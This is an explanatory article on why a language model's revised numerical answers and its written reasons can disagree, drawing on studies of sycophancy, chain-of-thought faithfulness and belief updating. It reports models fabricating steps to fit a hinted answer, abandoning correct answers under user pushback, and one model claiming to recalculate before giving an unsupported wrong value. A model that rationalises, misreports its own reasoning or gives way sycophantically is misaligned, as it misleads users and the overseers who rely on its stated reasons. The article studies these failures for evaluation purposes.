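# When a language model's number and its written reasons disagree after revision

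## What counts as a mismatch between a model's number and its reasons

People increasingly ask large language models for numbers, such as the probability of an election result, a mark for an essay, or the total of a calculation. The model usually gives a short justification with the number. When a user asks it to reconsider, both can change, but they do not always change together. For example, a forecast may drop while the text beside it describes good news.

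This is a practical problem for anyone who reads the reasons to check the number, as many researchers do. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They estimate that 21.7% of them base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that this text reflects how the model reached its answer.

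### How a model writes a number and its reasons

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. It produces the "55" in "55%" the same way it produces any other word. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can yield 60% on one run and 65% on the next.

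Whether the model writes its number or its reasons first, the first part becomes input to the second. If the number comes first, the model cannot go back and change it while writing the reasons.

The person who designs the prompt decides whether the number or the reasons come first, often without commenting on it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers, and compared putting the critique before the verdict with putting it after. In the revision experiments in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), the required output for a film review puts the rating before the comment, so the model explains each revised rating after giving it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a conclusion-first format as committing the model to an answer before it has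 generated the reasoning that would inform that answer.

Text can influence only what is written after it, but the order doesn't show whether a model's reasons influenced its number, because models can plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, had planned the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept inside the model, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". A model could likewise have planned the percentage at the end of a paragraph before it began the paragraph.

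A model's written reasons come in two forms. A *rationale* is the justification it writes for the reader beside its number. A *reasoning trace* is the working that a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before replying) writes before its visible reply, often in a separate channel. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) explains that some models enclose the trace in "think" tags. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, split each output into a trace, an optional explanation and a final answer. A mismatch can occur between the trace and the explanation, or between the explanation and the answer. The trace and the rationale are not always separate. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, turned off the native thinking mode of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and asked it to reason inside the reply, so the same text served as both.

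### Four kinds of revision prompt

A *revision prompt* is a follow-up request for a model to reconsider an answer, with or without new evidence. The simplest kind just repeats the question. In the version that Tao and colleagues call self-revision, the model receives only the task and its earlier response, then either keeps or changes that response.

A challenge adds pressure. The best-known wording is "Are you sure?" Li and colleagues used eight such strategies, including expressing doubt, appealing to experts or consensus, and suggesting a specific wrong answer.

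Other prompts supply new evidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave a model questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, first alone and then with a dated news snippet. Both prompts use the same instructions and neither asks the model to reconsider, so comparing the two answers isolates the effect of the news on the number.

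Finally, a prompt can present another party's answer. In Tao and colleagues' peer-revision condition, the model sees a different annotator's rating and explanation and must agree or disagree with them.

The line between evidence and no evidence is less sharp than this grouping suggests. A user who names a different answer may know something. Tao and colleagues also ran a condition in which the prompt truthfully told the model that its previous answer was wrong. That message gives no argument, but it does give one bit of information about the problem, and a sensible reasoner would act on it. "Are you sure?" from a stranger gives much less information, though perhaps still some.

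### One forecast, four mismatches

In a made-up example, a user asks a model whether a city council will approve a new tram line this year, and the model answers 60%. The user then tells the model that the council's finance committee has endorsed the plan. The model writes that approval is now more likely, but lowers its number to 55%. The percentages come from an illustration by Yuan and colleagues, in which a forecaster moves from 60% to 65% on supporting news and a model falls to 55%.

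Small changes to the reply produce other faults:

| Kind of mismatch | What the model writes | Number it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | The endorsement makes approval more likely | 55% |
| Wrong size | The endorsement makes approval slightly more likely | 85% |
| Wrong copy | A derivation that ends in 70% | 60% |
| Stale text | The original reasons for 60%, unchanged | 75% |

A checker needs different information to notice the fault in each row. A wrong copy is visible in a single reply. Noticing a wrong direction requires the earlier number, because 55% beside "more likely" looks unremarkable to someone who never saw the 60%. To recognise stale text, the checker needs both the earlier number and the earlier rationale. Wrong size depends on how large a change "slightly" can describe, and reasonable readers will differ about that.

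Yuan and colleagues measure the direction of an update separately from its size. They define an update as Δp = p<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>, the later probability minus the earlier one, which for the tram forecast gives 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. The sign of Δp gives the direction, and changes smaller than a set threshold count as no movement, as the fall to 55% would with a threshold of ten points. However, they compare the model's update with the shift among human forecasters, while a mismatch is between the update and the model's own written reasons. If the human forecasters had also dropped to 55%, perhaps because they had expected a stronger endorsement, the model's update would match theirs and still contradict its rationale.

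A *mismatch* is a final number that a competent reader of the rationale or trace would not infer from it. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to multiple-choice questions in *Beg to Differ*. They cut the final answer off each trace and asked evaluators which option the remaining text supported, or to mark it "inconclusive". Pairs of human annotators chose the same answer 80% of the time, so competent readers do not always agree even when there are only a few options. A percentage scale is harder because hardly any rationale singles out one value, so the workable test is whether the number falls within a range that the rationale supports. If a model starts at 60% and then writes that the event is "more likely", both 63% and 68% are acceptable and 55% is not.

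An *auditor model* is a second model that can read the written reasons in the reader's place and check whether they support the number. Zhang and colleagues used one to check critiques against verdicts. Unlike the evaluators in Ovalle and colleagues' procedure, their auditor sees the verdict while it reads, which makes it easier to find support for that verdict.

A number that departs from the model's opening reasons should not count as a mismatch if the model explains the change. For example, a model may begin by describing the committee's endorsement as good news, then note that everyone had expected it and that the same news item mentions a funding delay, and settle on 55%. Under Han and colleagues' definition, an output is still coherent when a later part departs from an earlier one, provided that the later part identifies what was wrong with the earlier part and justifies the change.

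### Correct, consistent, faithful

Three properties of a reply are easy to confuse. *Correctness* is whether the number is right. *Consistency* is whether the written reasons agree with the number, regardless of what produced them. *Faithfulness* is whether the written reasons describe what actually produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and point out that an explanation can have one without the other.

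Arithmetic gives clearer examples than forecasting, where a single outcome cannot prove a 60% forecast wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It calculates the third side as 16, then writes 13 a few lines later without comment. Its answer, 30, is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps, because using 16 would give 33. The steps are also unfaithful, because the 13 must have come from some computation that the text leaves out.

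A model's reasons can also agree with its answer without showing what led to it. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a false hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, making up a cosine of 0.8 because it needed that value to get there. The derivation matches the wrong answer but omits the hint that led to it.

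A rationale can be faithful, in a narrow sense, without being consistent with the number. Suppose that the tram model has the scale backwards and treats its percentage as the chance of rejection. The favourable news causes the drop from 60% to 55%, and the rationale correctly names that news as the cause, but the number is wrong and no reader would infer it from the rationale. Most of the literature would not call this rationale faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, hold that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, although they grant that a model could use the same internal parameters while giving contradictory answers. Han and colleagues make consistency part of their formula for faithfulness, alongside a test of whether different reasoning changes the output. Barez and colleagues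 require an explanation to disclose every critical cause, and the tram rationale omits the reversed scale. The stricter usage is sensible for certifying an explanation, but for diagnosing a fault it obscures the useful fact that the model had registered the news and went wrong only afterwards.

For anyone auditing a model, the more troublesome reply is one that is correct and consistent but unfaithful. Asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic found that it had run two computations in parallel, one approximating the total and the other determining the last digit. An auditor could not tell this from the reply. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) argues that a consistent chain of reasoning doesn't show whether the model reasoned step by step or added the explanation afterwards, and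 that finding out requires altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes to match.

A correct answer is not much evidence that a model's reasons are faithful either. Across twelve open models, Han and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for model and task, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association. In tests of clinical models, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that only 19.2% of the symptoms in the models' explanations drove the answer. These studies measure faithfulness in different ways, so their figures can't be combined.

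### Four candidate causes and a puzzle

The tram forecast might come back at 55% for any of four reasons. The first is *revision instability*, a change in an answer on re-asking that no new evidence explains. Detecting it requires a *resampling baseline*, a measure of how much answers vary when someone asks the same question afresh. The second is loss in translating words to a scale. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, a grading model names a student's key error but still awards too many marks. The third is a *hand-off failure*, in which the trace concludes one answer and the reply gives another. In experiments by Li and colleagues, for example, a model reasoned its way to option C and answered D. The fourth is *post-hoc rationalisation*, writing reasons to fit an answer already settled on other grounds, as with the invented cosine.

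Rationalisation is a poor explanation for a visible mismatch, though it is probably the first that comes to mind when a model's reasons look wrong. Reasons written to fit a number should agree with it. People also make up reasons to fit a choice. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers handed participants a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the others explained their supposed choice. Zhang and colleagues found that critique and verdict agreed better in seven of eight settings when the verdict came first.

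A mismatch can be evidence against rationalisation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model rationalises in half of its replies, and that its reasons contradict its number in 2% of those replies and in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, 10 mismatches come from rationalisation and 50 from other causes, so a mismatch lowers the probability of rationalisation from one half to one sixth. Of the 940 replies without a mismatch, 490 are rationalised, or about 52%, so agreement between reasons and number barely changes the estimate. Under these assumptions, a monitor that looked only for mismatches would find 10 of the 500 rationalised replies.

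A mismatch is weaker evidence of how a model produced its reasons when the model can fail to fit them to its number. A model that has already written 55% still has the committee's endorsement in its prompt, and it may describe that news instead of defending the figure. Outdated reasons can also begin as rationalisation, if the model writes them to justify 60% and later changes the number without updating them.

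## How the number moves when a model is asked again without new evidence

In the tram example, suppose the user has no news about the finance committee and just asks the model to reconsider its 60%. The request adds no evidence, so it gives the model no reason to change the figure. If more thought would predictably lower the figure to 55%, the model should have answered 55% in the first place.

In probability theory, a rational forecaster's later estimate equals, on average, the present one, or E[p<sub>t</sub> | p<sub>0</sub>] = p<sub>0</sub>. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this property by fitting a line that predicts each change in a model's belief from its starting belief. For a rational reasoner, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, which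 the paper treats as entrenchment. A negative slope means that estimates tend to move back toward the middle.

Without new evidence, the number can still change for two reasons. The model picks its words partly at random, so the number may change by chance. Asking again also gives the model more computation, which may let it correct an error, such as a misread question or a mistake in addition. A user who sees 60% and then 55% can't tell which of these happened.

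### The resampling baseline

A researcher can measure how much the number varies by chance by asking the same question many times in fresh conversations, where the model can't see its earlier answers. Ten fresh answers to the tram question might be 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 60, 60, 65, 65 and 70%. They average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The difference between any two such answers has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a single fall from 60% to 55% is unremarkable. But if ten revised answers with a similar spread averaged 50%, the 10-point gap would be nearly four times its standard error, and chance would be a poor explanation.

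The baseline also helps avoid mistaking random variation for revision. If a first answer of 70% happened to be high for that model, the next will probably be lower even if the request to reconsider had no effect. The same applies to yes-or-no answers. If a model answers "yes" in 80% of fresh conversations, a second fresh answer will differ from the first 20% of the time after a "yes" and 80% of the time after a "no". Overall, the model would appear to revise its answer in 32% of cases without having reconsidered anything.

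*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to the user. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which a model had given its less common answer, then added a line of pushback from the user. In nine of ten models, an opposing opinion raised the rate of switching by 33 to 77 percentage points, and its wording made little difference. They attribute most of these switches to a "memoryless redraw", in which the model returns to its usual answer.

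The baseline depends heavily on the model. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B was completely certain in about 90% of cases before any pushback, compared with only 20% to 30% for Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B. A flip rate that would be unusual for Gemma could be ordinary variation for the other two.

Identifying corrected errors also requires knowing the right answer. A single change from wrong to right may be luck, so revised answers must be right more often than fresh ones to show that revision corrects errors.

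### Film ratings and multiple-choice mathematics

Tao and colleagues directly compared revision with this baseline. Five models answered each question once, then answered it again both with and without their first response in the prompt. The researchers ran each version ten times. About five human crowdworkers per item also answered and then revised under the same instructions.

In one task, models and people read film reviews, 908 in total, and estimated each one's rating from 1 to 10. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimated and true ratings. After revision, every model's error rose, while the average human error fell.

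| Rater | First error | Error after revision | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 | 1.855 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 | 2.242 | −0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 | 2.058 | −0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 | 2.021 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 | 1.937 | −0.06 |
| Human average | 2.431 | 1.997 | +0.14 |

The last column applies the paper's measure for ratings, ½·log<sub>2</sub>(MSE<sub>1</sub>/MSE<sub>2</sub>), where MSE<sub>1</sub> and MSE<sub>2</sub> are the mean squared errors before and after revision. This gives ½·log<sub>2</sub>(1.594/2.058), or about −0.18 bits, for Claude and ½·log<sub>2</sub>(2.431/1.997), or about +0.14 bits, for the human average. A gain of one bit would mean cutting the squared error to a quarter. Tao and colleagues caution that the measure only restates the ratio of the two errors, so it adds no evidence. They use it to put ratings and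 multiple-choice answers on one scale.

All five models did significantly worse when they revised their ratings than when they rated the reviews afresh. Over the ten runs, Claude's error averaged 1.592 when it rated afresh and 2.048 when it revised. People improved when they revised. They started out worse overall, which gave them more room to improve, but the top three annotators started about level with Claude, at 1.602, and still improved to 1.205.

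The results were quite different in mathematics, where the model sees a question and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and picks which of four explanations best matches that answer. For four of the five models, revised answers were as accurate as fresh ones. Claude's revised answers were slightly less accurate, at 80.9% against 82.9% for its fresh ones. The human average rose from 83% to 88%.

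On a third task, 250 questions about the order of events, the paper's text states that no model improved significantly over answering afresh, but its appendix shows Claude's score rising from 53.0% to 54.8% (p = 0.002). The gain is small, but it counts against the paper's broader claim that revision without outside information cannot help.

Another appendix repeats the mathematics task on two newer models, with five runs each. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, and both varied more from run to run after revising. The appendix has no film ratings for these models, so it doesn't show whether the larger of the two effects persists in them.

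Similar accuracy doesn't prove that a model merely sampled another answer. On the mathematics task, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, which looks like error detection. But resampling could produce some of this pattern, because models' answers tend to vary more on questions they get wrong. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

Even if a model can detect some of its errors, revising its answers may not raise its accuracy. For example, a model might get 800 of 1,000 questions right, then change 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It would lose 16 right answers and revise 40 wrong ones. If a third of those 40 revisions were correct, it would gain about 13 right answers, for a net loss of about three.

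That success rate is realistic. When models were truthfully told that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41.3% of the time, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, and Mistral and Llama each about 17%. A random guess among the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time.

### What revised ratings move towards

Tao and colleagues suggest that when a model revises a film rating, it moves the rating towards its own default. Suppose a review's true rating is 10, the model first predicts 9, and its default is 7. If revision pulls the 9 down to 8, the squared error rises from 1 to 4. The same pull would improve a rating that started far from the truth. This fits their finding that models mostly improved the human ratings they revised, which were less accurate to begin with, but usually made other models' ratings worse.

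The default that the model moves towards must be a general one. If a model moved towards the average of its own fresh ratings for the same review, its error would fall, because averaging removes random scatter. For the error to rise, the revised rating must move away from that average, perhaps towards the score the model tends to give films in general.

The researchers measured drift directly only in the text of the responses, and only in mathematics. They converted each written explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings of several fresh explanations for the same question. Revised explanations were closer to that average than the first ones, by 0.113 for GPT-4o and up to 0.178 for DeepSeek-R1 on a cosine scale. Revision moved human explanations 0.086 further away. If the models had just generated new explanations, the distance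 should have stayed about the same, so revision seems to have made their text more typical.

This measurement can't establish why the film ratings changed. Tao and colleagues acknowledge other possible mechanisms, including anchoring on the earlier text. The prompt is also partly responsible. It describes the earlier response as another annotator's and asks the model to agree or disagree, even when the response is the model's own. When a neutral prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised far less and their error rose less, though it still rose.

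### Hiding and showing the first answer

Unlike a person, a language model has access to its first answer only if that answer is in its prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to separate the effect of answering again from the effect of seeing the first answer. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or replaced with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank.

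When the first answer and the advice were both blank, the model received no new evidence. This condition is the study's baseline, although the change of wording may itself have had some effect.

The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in every condition. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. GPT-4o, also given blank advice, changed its answer 35.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

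A model that repeats "60%" when asked to reconsider gives very little independent confirmation, because part of the agreement comes from having the first figure in the conversation. A user who wants a second opinion would do better to start a new conversation.

Copying explains only part of why a model keeps an answer it can see. Whether the prompt presents that answer as the model's own seems to matter more. In a simple test of which of two numbers was even, the model changed its visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about the same as when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open-weight models, which gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers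 than to identical ones from a user. This may help explain why the models in Tao and colleagues' experiment abandoned good ratings so readily, since the prompt attributed those ratings to someone else.

Contrary advice had the opposite effect. Gemma switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Some movement is reasonable here, because advice with a known accuracy is evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should become

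(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

a fall of 17 points, and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's updates after contrary advice averaged about 2.6 times the correct size. A fall that large would leave 37%, and the model would switch to A. GPT-4o overreacted by a factor of 2.4. Both models gave supporting advice roughly its proper weight, so the researchers doubt that sycophancy alone accounts for the results.

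### Repeated challenges

Earlier research focused on how often a challenge makes a model abandon its answer. *Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie et al., 2023) and the FlipFlop experiment (Laban et al., 2023) both questioned models' answers and found that accuracy dropped. FlipFlop tested ten models with five wordings of the challenge. Huang and Zhang note that it had no matched control (a replay of the same conversation without the challenge). Its flip rate therefore includes changes that would have happened anyway.

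He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the challenge continues. They sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row and modelled the answers as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two states are right and wrong. Let p<sub>TF</sub> be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and p<sub>FT</sub> the chance that a wrong one becomes right. If a<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy at turn i, then

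a<sub>i+1</sub> = (1 − p<sub>TF</sub>)a<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>FT</sub>(1 − a<sub>i</sub>),

and in the long run accuracy settles at p<sub>FT</sub> / (p<sub>TF</sub> + p<sub>FT</sub>). For example, with p<sub>TF</sub> = 0.10 and p<sub>FT</sub> = 0.05, a model that starts at 40% drops to 39% after one challenge and eventually to 33%. The starting accuracy does not appear in the long-run formula, so enough challenges would erase any advantage the first answer had.

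Telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again" lowered its accuracy on mathematical word problems from 40.7% to 30.1% at the lowest point. With "Are you sure?", accuracy started at 41.4% and the lowest measured value was 36.4%, though the chain extrapolates an eventual fall to 25.8%. When the researchers repeated 500 of the questions without any challenge, accuracy varied by only 0.2% to 2.8%, so the follow-up messages caused most of the decline. They did not calculate error bars.

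Changing answers can also raise accuracy when a model starts with low accuracy. GPT-4.1-nano rose about two points from roughly 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. He et al. suggest that random switching could be the cause, because a model that starts below chance has more wrong answers to change than right ones.

Results for newer models depend on what the user says. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations about 240 moral dilemmas with and without a single line of pushback, and measured the difference in how often the model flipped its verdict. A fairly confident statement of the opposite verdict raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that proposed no verdict raised it by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to the mild challenge (21.7 points) than to the opposite verdict (13.1 points). Across ten models, susceptibility to opinions was almost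 uncorrelated with susceptibility to challenges. Claude Opus 5 hardly moved in response to an opposing opinion, even on dilemmas where its fresh answers were divided.

### Uncertainty inside the model

Most models were easier to move when they were already unsure. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, the effect of pushback was about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's 21 fresh answers were split than on those where they all agreed. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer less often when its initial confidence was high.

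Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, examined uncertainty in models' internal probabilities. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", then presented a counter-claim with a source and a supporting study. Although this gave the models new evidence, the experiment shows how well internal uncertainty predicts a change of answer.

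For two open-weight models, they read the probability p<sub>i</sub> of each of the seven ratings and calculated the normalised entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub> / log<sub>2</sub> 7. The entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one rating and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly across all seven. They then compared the entropy with a measure of persuasion, which divides the change in rating by the strength of the source and the evidence. A two-point change gives a higher persuasion score when it follows an anonymous Reddit user's pilot study than when it follows a large trial cited by the World Health Organization.

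The associations were weak. In Llama-3.3-70B, the change in entropy had a correlation of 0.19 with the size of the persuasion score. In Qwen3.5-9B, that correlation was not significant, but the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty had a correlation of 0.18 with the size of the score. Each of these correlations accounts for less than 4% of the variation, which is too little to predict whether a particular answer will move.

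### Whether the reasons moved too

Kumaran and colleagues recorded only the letter of the chosen option and the probabilities behind it. In the simple follow-up runs by He and colleagues, the model could also answer only with a letter. These experiments can't show whether a model's reasons changed with its answer, because the model wrote no reasons. Qi and Lerman did collect a short explanation after each rating, but they analysed the ratings and probabilities.

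Tao and colleagues collected a comment with every film rating but did not test whether the comment supported the number. Their results therefore don't show whether the comment became less favorable when a rating fell from 9 to 8 or praised the film as much as before.

A recording method can also hide a revision. In one design in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), the model chooses whether to keep or change its first answer, and that choice determines the final answer. If it writes a new number but chooses "KEEP", the first number remains the final answer. Someone who looked only at final answers would see no revision, even though the full reply contains two different numbers.

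*Who Flips?* (2026) examined wording and found that models were more likely to abandon an answer if their original response was long or full of hedges. Models also wrote longer justifications when they kept their answer. Length and hedging are surface features, so they reveal little about whether the reasons supported the answer.

Huang and Zhang used an arithmetic task and checked whether each reply contained at least three intermediate values. Without pushback, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies did. Under four of the six civil forms of pushback, the share rose to between 70% and 91%, and most of the replies with written work reached the correct side. A challenge often led this model to recalculate.

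Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer when the user disagreed, even without new evidence. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing view, 98% of its replies without visible work switched sides, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had traced 54 rounds of a calculation and ended on the correct side. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, then gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation.

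## How the number moves when new evidence arrives

News that the finance committee has endorsed the tram line gives the model a reason to change its 60% estimate, whereas a bare request to reconsider does not. Bayes' rule gives the correct new figure once the model has judged how strong the news is as evidence.

### How far an endorsement should move 60%

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 60% has odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. To update them, the forecaster multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence E would be if the hypothesis H were true with how probable it would be otherwise:

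posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Suppose the committee is twice as likely to endorse a plan the council will approve as one the council will reject. Its endorsement then doubles the odds of approval from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

If the starting probability is 60%, a rationale that reads "this doubles the odds" implies a revised probability of 75%. If the model gives 65% instead, the odds have risen only from 1.5 to 1.86, a factor of 1.24. The number has moved in the stated direction, but by too little, and a reader can measure the error without knowing the subject.

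This check takes the likelihood ratio from the model's own text. Most research on updating instead compares the number only with a norm, such as how human forecasters revise theirs.

Few rationales state a likelihood ratio. Most use phrases like "somewhat more likely", which someone has to map to a scale before checking whether the number matches.

The size of the change also depends on the starting forecast. Doubling the odds adds 15 percentage points to a forecast of 60%, but only 4.5 points to one of 5% and 2.4 points to one of 95%. If the forecast was already near 0% or 100%, a small change is consistent with written reasons that call the evidence "strong".

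### Evidence with a known direction

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models' probabilities move the right way. Each item has a photo caption, a hypothesis about the scene, and two human-written sentences, one written to strengthen the hypothesis and one to weaken it. In separate calls, the model gave a probability after reading the caption alone and after reading it with each sentence. Jhang ran the main tests on 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, using 120 or 240 items.

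In every configuration, the average probability moved in the labelled direction, by 16 to 29 points. In the seven configurations for which Jhang also reports the gap between the two updated probabilities, the probability was 35 to 57 points higher after the strengthening sentence than after the weakening one.

Individual updates were less reliable. GPT-6.1-sol moved in the labelled direction 83% of the time and the wrong way 9% of the time. For OLMo-2-7B, those figures were 55% and 16%. In OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the two small models that Jhang ran locally, 16% to 29% of updates left the number unchanged, depending on the type of sentence.

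Some of the wrong-way moves may reflect sensible readings of the scene. On a few items, 12 or 13 of the 15 configurations moved against the label, which suggests the label is doubtful. In another item, children watch a soda bottle "launched into the air", and one Gemini model's probability fell from 90% to 5%. Jhang interprets this as the model taking the bottle for a homemade rocket rather than something a child had thrown. A rationale that gave this reading would be consistent with the fall, even though the move counts as an error against the label. Jhang scored only the numbers and did not compare them with written reasons.

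Jhang also presented the same sentences as hearsay by starting them with "Someone said that", which reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. An anonymous report may be false, so it should move the probability less, but still in the same direction. Yet wrong-way moves became more common in all seven configurations for which Jhang compares the rates. In one case, a caption described college football players and the new sentence stated that they were all ten years old. A Gemma model's probability fell from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented the sentence as fact, but rose to 100% when the prompt presented it as hearsay. A model that simply disbelieved the report should have stayed near 80%.

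### Noise between calls

The two probabilities come from separate calls, so chance affects both. Jhang estimated the size of this effect, the resampling baseline, by repeating the prompts for 20 items. Two answers to the same prompt differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1-sol.

Noise on this scale can reverse the apparent direction of an update. Suppose a model's forecasts follow a bell curve, vary as much as Qwen3-8B's, and average 60% before the endorsement and 75% after it. About 11% of before-and-after pairs would then show a fall. If the endorsement justified a rise of only 5 points, about a third of pairs would show a fall. With GPT-6.1-sol's smaller variation, only about 4% would show a fall for the same 5-point rise.

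Jhang's data partly fit this account. Across the 15 configurations, between 45% and 77% of the wrong-way moves were 10 points or smaller. In more than half of all wrong-way cases, the model's probability after the strengthening sentence was still at least as high as its probability after the weakening one.

These figures apply to separate calls. In a conversation, the model can see its first number, and Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggest that seeing an earlier answer keeps the next one close to it. A model that can see its earlier 60% when it writes "more likely" can also choose a number above 60%. A drop to 55% is therefore harder to attribute to chance, but ruling chance out would require repeating the second turn many times with the same first answer.

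### Updates that rounding hides

Evidence can affect a model without changing its number. A model that tends to give round numbers may answer 60% before and after seeing evidence that warrants a 2-point change. A model that starts at 100% cannot go higher. In Jhang's three main configurations, 25% to 42% of direct answers were at or below 5% or at or above 95%, counting the initial estimates as half of the total.

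To get around this, Jhang also asked each model for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. For OLMo-2-7B, the share of unchanged answers fell from 29% to about 1%. But the share of wrong-way moves rose from about 16% to 40%, while the share of right-way moves rose only from 55% to 59%. The finer measurement therefore mostly added noise where answers had looked unchanged. An auditor who sees an unchanged number beside the words "slightly more likely" can't tell whether the evidence had no effect on the model's estimate or rounding hid the effect.

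The researcher's choice of scale can have the same effect. In the EvolveCast experiment by Yuan and colleagues, models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that starts at 6 cannot report a rise from 60% to 63%, and 75% has to become either 7 or 8. The experiment compared the models' changes with those of the human crowd on Metaculus, whose forecast could move in much smaller steps.

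The experiment used 1,613 pairs of questions and news items and six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers labelled each forecast as moving up, moving down or staying still, and counted even the smallest change as movement. The models' labels matched the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three labels at random would match a third of the time, so these results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that models often get the direction right.

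The models did better when the researchers asked only for the direction, not a probability. A reasoning model based on Llama matched the crowd in 49% of cases, compared with 34% when the researchers inferred the direction from its two forecasts. It apparently understood more of the news than its forecasts reflected. If so, a model could describe the effect of the news correctly and still give a number that doesn't reflect it. However, the 49% and the 34% come from different prompts, and the researchers did not check whether the reasons in any reply agreed with its number.

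Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models moved too little, but their main results don't establish this. As Jhang points out, they report the squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's, which doesn't show whether the model moved too much or too little. They also rescale the crowd's probabilities with a formula that compresses them. If the crowd moves from 60% to 75% on an outcome that later occurs, the rescaled movement is only about 8 points, so a model that copied the crowd's raw probabilities would appear to overreact.

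The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the chosen article, which a program picked for its similarity to a comment on the forecasting site. Adding every earlier article lowered agreement in the two larger reasoning models, from 35% to 32% in one and from 34% to 30% in the other.

### Good news and bad news in intensive care

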